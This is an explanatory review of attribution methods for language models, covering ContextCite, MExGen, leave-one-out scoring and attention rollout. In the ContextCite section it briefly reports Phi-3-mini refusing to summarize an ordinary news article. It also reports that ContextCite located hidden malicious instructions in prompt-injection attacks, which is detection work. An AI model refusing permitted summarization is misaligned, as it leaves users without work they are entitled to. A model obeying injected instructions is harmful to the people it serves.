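Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If removing a word gives an answer with a similarity of 0.7 to the original, the word may have had no effect, because two runs of the unchanged prompt might differ just as much. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this with distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which compares two collections of answers instead of two single answers.

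They don't delete the word. They have GPT-4 suggest a few near-synonyms and swap these in one at a time, since they want to measure how the answers respond to a small change. In their code, the model answers the original prompt 40 times and each changed prompt 40 times. An embedding model then converts every answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" end up close together. The size of the effect is the energy distance:

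$$E = 2A - B - C$$

$A$ is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the changed one, $B$ is the average distance between two answers to the original, and $C$ is the average distance between two answers to the changed prompt. If the swap had no effect, all three averages would be about equal and the energy distance $E$ would be close to zero, however varied the answers were. With $A = 0.30$, $B = 0.20$ and $C = 0.22$, $E$ is 0.18.

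A permutation test checks whether such a distance could be due to chance. It pools the 80 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and recomputes $E$, repeating this 500 times. If ten of the 500 splits give a distance of 0.18 or more, the p-value is 0.02. Rauba and colleagues average both $E$ and the p-value over a word's synonyms and its occurrences in the prompt. Averaging p-values makes the test conservative. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.01 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.34, so the test can miss a real effect of a single synonym.

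The method needs about 6,000 answers for a 50-word prompt with three synonyms per word. It also measures the effect of replacing a word with a synonym rather than deleting it, as leave-one-out does. If replacing "chest" with "thoracic" leaves a diagnosis unchanged, the model may still depend heavily on the location of the pain. The same test can be used with deletions, since it works with any change to the prompt.

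Rauba and colleagues compared the word rankings of seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and the highest between any two models was 0.44. They take this as evidence that models are sensitive to different words. But some of the disagreement may be noise. In their medical example, a description of a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and words with no real effect would be ranked in random order. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did stabilize as they sampled more answers.

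### Scoring sentences and passages

Single tokens are impractical units for scoring long prompts. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences and have as many as 872, according to Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Leaving out one sentence at a time takes 873 forward passes for the longest article, and leaving out one token at a time would take many times more. Removing a whole sentence also leaves grammatical text, and a highlighted sentence is easier to interpret than hundreds of faintly colored word pieces.

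Scoring larger units loses some detail, but a paragraph's score can still closely track the combined scores of its sentences. On HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining several documents, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the score for removing a paragraph and the sum of the scores for its sentences. The two would not match for a paragraph that states the crucial fact twice, because each of the two sentences could score zero while the paragraph scored highly.

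Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain, because sentences refer to one another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John, so the removal adds a claim that John sometimes visits San Francisco as well as hiding where Charlie lives.

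### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sentences at once. It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts how the real model's output changes when parts of the prompt are missing. For each of $n$ random removals, ContextCite keeps every sentence with probability ½ and computes the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer. The list $v$ has a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each sentence removed. The surrogate then predicts the log-odds of the answer from $v$:

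$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)} - b - w\cdot v_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j}|w_j|$$

Each weight $w_j$ is the score of sentence $j$. The last term, with $\lambda = 0.01$, is the LASSO penalty on the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, although a surrogate with 98 weights would normally need at least 98 observations. The penalty makes this possible because most answers depend on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of removals needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. Going from 98 sentences to 872 therefore increases the number by only about half, provided that $k$ stays the same. The same 32 passes can also be used to score every statement in the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adapts this procedure to score individual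 tokens and introduces AT2, a method that needs less compute.

The random removals also help with redundancy. Suppose two sentences both give the bakery's opening date and, as with the either-word classifier, one of them is enough for an output of 1. Under random removal, the output averages 1 when the first sentence is present and ½ when it is absent, so an unpenalized linear fit gives each sentence a weight of ½. But this weight shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With five sentences that all state the date, each one matters only when the other four are missing, so its weight is 1/16. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear surrogate to fail in such cases and suggest checking its predictions on removals it was not fitted to.

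### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare methods, and later papers often adopt similar ones. The top-$k$ drop is an erasure test. One removes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences together and measures the fall in the log-probability of the original answer:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \text{ without the top } k)$$

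If the log-probability is −2 with the full prompt and −9 without the top three sentences, the top-3 drop is 7. When only the top sentence is removed ($k = 1$), no method can produce a larger drop than leave-one-out, because leave-one-out ranks sentences by the drop from removing each one alone.

The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores, and not only the highest. One draws random removals, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain in each, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. Suppose that sentences A, B and C have scores of 4, 1 and 0.5:

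| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| A | 4 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.02 |

The sums rank the removals correctly except that they swap the first two rows, so the rank correlation is 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the whole order was correct.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each dataset. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of textual similarity. The linear datamodeling score somewhat favors ContextCite, because it is computed on prompts with half of their sentences randomly removed, and ContextCite is fitted to the same kind of prompt. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single sentence from the full prompt.

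Linear datamodeling scores were lower when the units were single words instead of sentences. One suggested explanation is that an answer depends on more words than sentences, and that words depend more strongly on one another than sentences do.

ContextCite helped find malicious instructions hidden in documents. In attacks on the same two models, the hidden text was the highest-scoring source more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 examples. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite pointed to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the hidden text. The model also refused without the attack, so the sentence was probably the real cause.

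### MExGen: from large units to small

A researcher who wants word-level scores can limit them to the most important sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MExGen. It scores the sentences, rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, and selects the sentences that are both above a threshold and among the top few. It then splits the selected sentences into phrases or words and scores everything again, leaving the other sentences whole. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and splits only the top sentence. For a prompt of 20 sentences with 20 words each, splitting one sentence into words takes 20 removals in the first round and 39 in the second (20 words and 19 whole sentences), compared with 400 for scoring every word. If other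 text in the prompt can substitute for a sentence, that sentence can score low in the first round, and MExGen then never scores its words individually.

MExGen can compute the scores in three ways. One is leave-one-out. Another, C-LIME, fits a linear surrogate as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at a time so that the prompts stay close to the original. The third, L-SHAP, estimates Shapley values from the removal of neighboring units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared all three with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that estimates Shapley values for spans of text. They removed the top-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured the area under the curve of the damage, so higher is better:

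| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, one-sentence news summaries | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, longer news summaries | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large, questions | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

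The rows use different measures of damage, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Leave-one-out was never far behind the best MExGen version. C-LIME's small gain takes a lot of extra computation, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend five to ten removals per unit for it, while leave-one-out uses one.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested how much the choice between fixed and regenerated answers matters. They scored the same prompts with the log-probability of the original answer and with five text-similarity measures. For DistilBART, the rankings from the five similarity measures had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probability. For Flan-T5-Large, the correlations with log-probability were 0.44 to 0.47. Leave-one-out scores for the same prompt may therefore differ considerably between two papers just because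 probabilities were available for only one of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability when it is available, because its rankings also did well when they measured the damage in other ways.

In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought that scores based on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, better explained how the model had produced its summary, while 35% chose log-probability. This is evidence of how plausible the explanations seem to people, not how faithful they are to the model.

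Another method is to ask the model which parts of the prompt it used. On one-sentence summaries, the language model Granite-3.3-8B's own ranking scored 9.5 on the removal test, against 18.9 for leave-one-out with log-probability. The ranking from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 13.5 on longer summaries, the same as leave-one-out with a text measure. Stronger models have appeared since, and their rankings may compare better with leave-one-out.

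Shapley values for long prompts still require more computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe TextGenSHAP, a 2023 method that speeds up the sampling with speculative decoding, in which a fast procedure drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. TextGenSHAP requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Programming prompts

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts TokenSHAP to programming as FeatureSHAP. FeatureSHAP uses a language model to help split a written specification into meaningful pieces, and a parser to split code into its top-level statements. A prompt of 200 tokens might become eight pieces, which have only 256 subsets. FeatureSHAP compares regenerated code using a measure that accounts for wording, syntax and data flow, and compares code summaries using BERTScore.

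Their test fixes one fault in TokenSHAP's by keeping only the prompts for which inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, left the model's output exactly the same. The models were GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, and they always chose the most probable token, so the outputs didn't vary by chance. Each prompt's scores add up to 1. The inserted sentence received 0.010 to 0.049 on average, depending on the model and task, while random scoring gave it 0.161 to 0.194.

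Vitale and colleagues then inserted sentences from other programming tasks into the prompts and compared FeatureSHAP's scores with GPT-5-mini's ratings of how important each piece was. GPT-5-mini gave the irrelevant sentence a lower average score than FeatureSHAP did in three of the eight comparisons, so judging relevance from the text alone worked nearly as well as FeatureSHAP.

The test is also easier than it looks, because an ordinary leave-one-out score for the inserted sentence must be exactly zero. Deleting the sentence restores the original prompt, and Vitale and colleagues kept only cases in which the two prompts give identical outputs. The test can detect a method that assigns importance to text with no effect, but it cannot show that FeatureSHAP improves on plain leave-one-out. It is also unclear how much the two methods differ here. The paper reports a sampling ratio of 0, which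 in TokenSHAP means running only the leave-one-out prompts, but it also describes excluding prompts with more than 12 pieces so that exact Shapley values would be feasible to compute.

### Removing steps from written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the text that follows. A researcher can therefore remove a reasoning step in the same way as a prompt sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called AttriCoT, which removes each prompt sentence and each reasoning step in turn and records the average log-probability of every later step. With 10 prompt sentences and 40 steps, 51 forward passes produce a complete table of which pieces affect which later steps.

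AttriCoT then fits a linear model to these measurements. With single removals and no penalty on the weights, the fitted weights are exactly the leave-one-out scores, so fitting changes the scores only when the researcher adds other removals. An extended version also removes random pairs of pieces.

Wei and colleagues tested four open DeepSeek and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored up to 15–30% higher on an erasure test than an earlier method that masks sentences, and 70–165% higher than the method of asking a model which steps mattered.

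These scores describe the reasoning as written, with all later steps held fixed. If a model calculates 12 × 4 = 48 and then writes "So the total is 48," removing the calculation hardly affects the final answer, because the next sentence repeats the result. To find out whether the model needed the calculation, one must also delete everything after it and let the model continue. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often regenerate the removed idea later, so it proposes measuring a sentence's effect only in continuations where that sentence's content never reappears.

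Such resampling takes far more compute than a forward pass. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used it and found that sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty affected the outcome more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. The pattern appeared in two models derived from DeepSeek's R1, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. This is probably because a model that still has its plan can redo a missing calculation, whereas a different plan leads to different calculations.

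*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) instead looks for the shortest set of steps that still leads to the correct answer. The single sentence that states the answer would meet this criterion, so the paper also requires the steps it keeps to form a text that the model could plausibly have written.

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) applies leave-one-out to an AI agent's record of its steps and tool calls, to find the sentence that led to a particular action. The top-ranked sentence was correct in 81.25% of the test cases, and one of the top five was correct in all of them. 81.25% is 13 out of 16, so there may have been as few as 16 cases.

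## Do attention weights agree with leave-one-out scores?

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with leave-one-out scores in models simpler than transformers, and found only weak agreement. In these models, a bidirectional LSTM turned each word of a text into a vector, a single attention layer weighted the vectors, and a final layer classified the text from their weighted average. Because each word had only one attention weight, there was no need to choose among layers and heads.

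For each text, Jain and Wallace took three steps:

1. Run the model on the full text, and record the attention weights and the output.
2. Remove each word in turn, run the model again, and compute the total variation distance between the two outputs.
3. Compare the ranking of the words by attention weight with their ranking by that distance, using Kendall's tau.

Kendall's tau is a correlation for rankings. If there are no ties, it is

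$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. In "A dull but beautiful film", removing "beautiful", "dull" and "but" changed the output by 0.55, 0.15 and 0.10. Suppose that their attention weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The rankings disagree about "beautiful" and "dull" but agree on the other two pairs, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

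The average tau between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the label. At 0.05, the rankings put just over half of the pairs in the same order, hardly better than chance. At 0.44, they agree on 72% of the pairs. The table lists some of the results, with one number per label where the paper separates them:

| Dataset | Average words | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients | Attention and gradients, averaging model |
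|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| bAbI, second task | 67 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Stanford film reviews | 19 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Diabetes in hospital records (MIMIC) | 1,858 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
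| SNLI sentence pairs | 14 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 |

The averaging model in the last column has no LSTM. It transforms each word's embedding separately, so the vector for "waste" contains information only about "waste". With this model, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was also higher, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlation, because each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text.

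Leave-one-out scores also agreed better with gradients than with attention weights, by an average of more than 0.2 in tau, with SNLI the only exception. Attention weights therefore disagreed with both leave-one-out scores and gradients, even though those two measures mostly agreed.

One objection is that most words in a long text hardly matter, so their order is close to random in both rankings. This lowers tau even if the rankings agree on the few important words. Jain and Wallace accept that this noise may have lowered their correlations, but reply that it should have affected the averaging model and the comparison with gradients just as much, and both had higher correlations. They don't rule out that attention and leave-one-out scores agree on the top few words.

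### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights without changing the text or the LSTM's vectors. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had originally received a large share of the attention. For the film review that contains "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006.

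In the other experiment, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on none of the same words. They often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In the film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01.

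The main exception was the diabetes task. When a record indicated diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record revealed the diagnosis.

These results make sense if the LSTM spreads evidence across the vectors for different words. If every vector in a negative review contains the information that the review is negative, any weighted average of those vectors contains it too, so the weights hardly affect the prediction. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that an LSTM's vectors for different words are very similar.

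### Deleting attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and reran only the final part of the model. The rescaling keeps the weighted average of the vectors at a normal length, so the final layer is less likely to receive an unusual input.

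Their models classified Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Each task had five or ten labels. The last attention layer weighted whole sentences in some models and words in others.

Serrano and Smith first deleted one weight at a time. Deleting the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than deleting a random one, which is evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But the difference was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the recurrent models that weighted sentences, deleting the largest weight left the predicted label unchanged in at least 84% of the texts in every dataset, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that this is partly due to redundancy, since several sentences of a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic.

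They therefore also deleted weights cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. They ranked the weights by size, at random, and by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each weight. The attention ranking, by size, usually needed fewer deletions than the random ranking but more than the gradient ranking. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words), the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

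Part of the gradient ranking's advantage may come from its use of sign. The ranking puts the vectors that support the predicted label first and those that oppose it last. Attention weights are always positive, so a vector with a large weight may support or oppose the label, and deleting an opposing vector makes the label harder to change. Signed leave-one-out scores had a similar advantage over absolute ones in erasure tests. Attention could therefore measure the size of each vector's effect fairly well and still do worse than the gradient ranking.

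Serrano and Smith also varied how far the encoder mixed information. With a recurrent encoder, which mixes information across the whole text, they often had to delete a large share of the attention weights before the label changed. They needed far fewer deletions with an encoder that mixed only neighboring words, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging model.

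### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to Jain and Wallace's changed weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, so it would not produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand. The search also had a lot of freedom, because Jain and Wallace ran it separately for every review. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output probability to preserve.

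Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned whether all the tasks needed attention. They trained models that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped both datasets, arguing that a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlation in the earlier table, 0.05, but AG News had one above 0.3, so an unnecessary attention layer doesn't always produce a low correlation.

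Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a new adversarial model to match the original model's outputs while giving very different attention weights, using one set of parameters for the whole dataset. The model succeeded, but it could not move the weights as far as Jain and Wallace had for the same drop in accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

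Their last test checked whether the original weights contained useful information. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and averages the results, using attention weights taken from another model. The last three columns of this table give its F1 scores:

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
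|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Stanford reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple model on every dataset. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on the two sets of film reviews. On diabetes they beat equal weights but did much worse than the LSTM's weights, and on anemia they did as well as the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights are therefore not arbitrary, because they identify words that are useful for the task. But this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. A list of strongly emotional words would probably also help a simple classifier of film reviews, though it contains no information about any particular LSTM.

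### Is leave-one-out a fair standard?

A low correlation counts against attention only if leave-one-out scores are a good measure of importance. According to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Neely and colleagues rejected this kind of comparison because it assumes that one of the two methods is nearly ideal. They found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. Jain and Wallace themselves consider it subjective how high the correlation should be.

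Redundancy shows how a sensible attention ranking can get a low score. Take an invented review in which either "awful" or "boring" is almost enough for the label, while "long" makes a small separate contribution:

| Word | Attention weight | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| boring | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| long | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Leave-one-out ranks "long" first, while attention ranks "awful" and "boring" above it. Most people would want the attention ranking, and Shapley values would also put both words above "long". The attention and leave-one-out rankings agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so tau is 0.33, about the average for the Stanford film reviews.

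Redundancy probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the averaging model's attention weights agreed much better with leave-one-out on the same texts. This comparison isn't conclusive, since an averaging model may add up the evidence from "awful" and "boring", while an LSTM may learn to classify a text as negative from one complaint. Serrano and Smith's cumulative deletions are more informative because they eventually remove all the substitutes. Attention still did worse than the gradient in those tests, although the sign accounts for some of the difference.

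Attention weights can also disagree with leave-one-out scores because each vector mixes information from several words. Deleting "waste" from the text removes its information from every vector, but its attention weight applies to everything in one vector, including information from the words around it. The weight could therefore measure that vector's importance perfectly and still disagree with the word's leave-one-out score.

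Attention weights apply to vectors that mix information from several tokens, so they can describe the attention layer accurately and still disagree with leave-one-out scores. But this doesn't justify showing them as a heatmap over words, because readers who see "waste" colored will take the weight to be about that word. Someone who wants to know whether the prediction depended on "waste" has more reason to trust the leave-one-out score, which measures the effect of deleting it.

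This is also why Bastings and Filippova prefer methods that score the input directly. They find it odd that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, since one could use the gradients instead. Using attention doesn't save much computation either. It takes one forward pass, while a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass and about one line of code.

They also warn that the debate concentrated on text classification, where attention may matter least. They cite Vashishth and colleagues, who found that random attention weights barely harmed text classifiers, while equal weights made a translation system much worse. Attention may therefore be more informative in translation, but another study they cite found that gradient-based methods were still better than attention at matching words with their translations.

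### What a transformer adds

A transformer has the same mixing problem in every layer after the first. Its attention weights also don't reflect the residual connections or the length of the value vectors, as with the token "a" in the first worked example. They don't show how later layers use what an attention head has copied, either. Those layers may not use it at all, or may use it as evidence against the label.

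Attention weights may reveal little about what a model will do. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), for example, studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, its attention to the word in the instruction averaged 0.011 if it broke the rule and 0.012 if it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads could still differ, but a heatmap of the averages would look the same whether the model obeyed or not.

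### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to correct for mixing and residual connections. It estimates how much of each vector came from each input token by following the attention weights back through all the layers.

For each layer $l$, rollout averages the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $W_l$, with one row for each token being updated. It then averages this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results from all the layers:

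$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R_l = A_l R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The entry of $R_l$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the estimated share of input token $j$ in vector $i$ after layer $l$. Here is an invented example with two tokens, "dull" and "film", and two layers:

| Token being updated | Layer 1 attention to "dull", "film" | With residual | Layer 2 attention to "dull", "film" | With residual |
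|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| film | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |

In the second layer, the attention weight from "film" to "dull" is only 0.2. But information from "dull" can reach the final vector for "film" by two routes. It can move to the position of "film" in the first layer and stay there, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Or it can stay at its own position in the first layer and move in the second, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Rollout adds these two values, so the share of "dull" is 0.36.

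Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token to the output. A route's capacity is that of its narrowest pipe rather than the product of the capacities along it. Attention flow takes far more computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

They tested both methods on a small transformer with six layers, trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular, and the word that matters is "key". They replaced each token in turn with a token for unknown words, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and correlated these leave-one-out scores with the attention from the classification token. The figures are Spearman rank correlations, averaged over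 2,000 sentences:

| Attention measured at | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Layer 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Layer 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.71, but raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69. The vectors have not mixed yet in that layer, so each weight belongs to one token. The high first-layer correlation supports the view that mixing is a large part of the problem, but it also means that rollout hardly improved on this model's best single layer.

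The evidence for larger models is weaker. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema compared attention only with gradients. The correlation at the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods with raw attention but no other method for assigning relevance.

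Rollout also does not account for the length of the value vectors, and gives the same map for every label. *AtMan* (2023) compares it with a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures how the output changes. On SQuAD questions, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the suppression method. This score is higher when a method highlights the relevant part of the text, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

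In current language models, rollout is skewed by attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information about the text. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout maps for six models, from BERT to Llama 3.2. The maps concentrate on a few unimportant tokens and look very similar for different sentences. Abnar and Zuidema had warned of a related bias in autoregressive models, where the first tokens receive more attention simply because every later token can attend to them.

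### Including the value vectors

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) corrected each attention weight by multiplying it by the length of its value vector, measured after the head's output matrix has transformed that vector.

Earlier work had found that many of BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. A head can therefore do almost nothing by attending to the separator. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so accounting for vector length matters most for special tokens and punctuation.

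BERT also gave common words shorter vectors, which reduced their influence. A word's frequency rank, counting from the most common word, had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. In a German-to-English translation system, the corrected weights matched words with their translations more accurately than the raw weights did.

Length alone can mislead, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction as well. If $o_i$ is the attention output for token $i$ and $\tilde v_j$ is the transformed value vector of token $j$, the contribution weight is

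$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

For a single head, the contribution weights of all the tokens add up to one. A negative weight means that the token pushes against the direction of the output. Here are the three measures for the earlier example in which a layer updates "waste", leaving out the output matrix:

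| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| a | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| waste | 0.24 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Both corrected measures put "waste" far ahead of "a", but only the contribution weight shows that "what" slightly opposes the result.

On average, the first token in Llama-3.1-8B received 71% of the attention but had a contribution weight of only 0.14. Among the other tokens, attention weights explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights. Multiplying attention weights by the cosine raised this to 83%, while multiplying them by relative length raised it only to 58%.

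### Removing tokens on GSM8K

To test whether contribution weights identify important tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran erasure tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B with GSM8K school mathematics problems. In each head of each layer, they scored a token by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones, ignoring the sign. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text. In a second version, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens, which should do little harm if the ranking is right.

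Contribution weights did best in both versions, for all four models and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst, and the two measures that included length but not direction came in between. Adding direction improved results the most. On multiple-choice and reading tasks, Llama also kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to remove.

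However, this result depends on Cunningham and Muça Cirone's decision not to remove attention sinks in the main test. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing tokens in order of attention made the models collapse immediately. They see this as a fault in attention, because it ranks meaningless tokens above meaningful ones. But the test favors rankings that cause more damage, so the collapse should count in attention's favor. Their other experiments suggest that the sinks matter to the model. Shrinking the first token's value vector toward zero steadily raised Llama's perplexity, apparently because that vector normally cancels small, unwanted contributions from other tokens.

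Whether a sink is important depends on the question. Someone looking for the part of a math problem that led to an answer has good reason to leave sinks out, but someone asking what the network needs to work does not.

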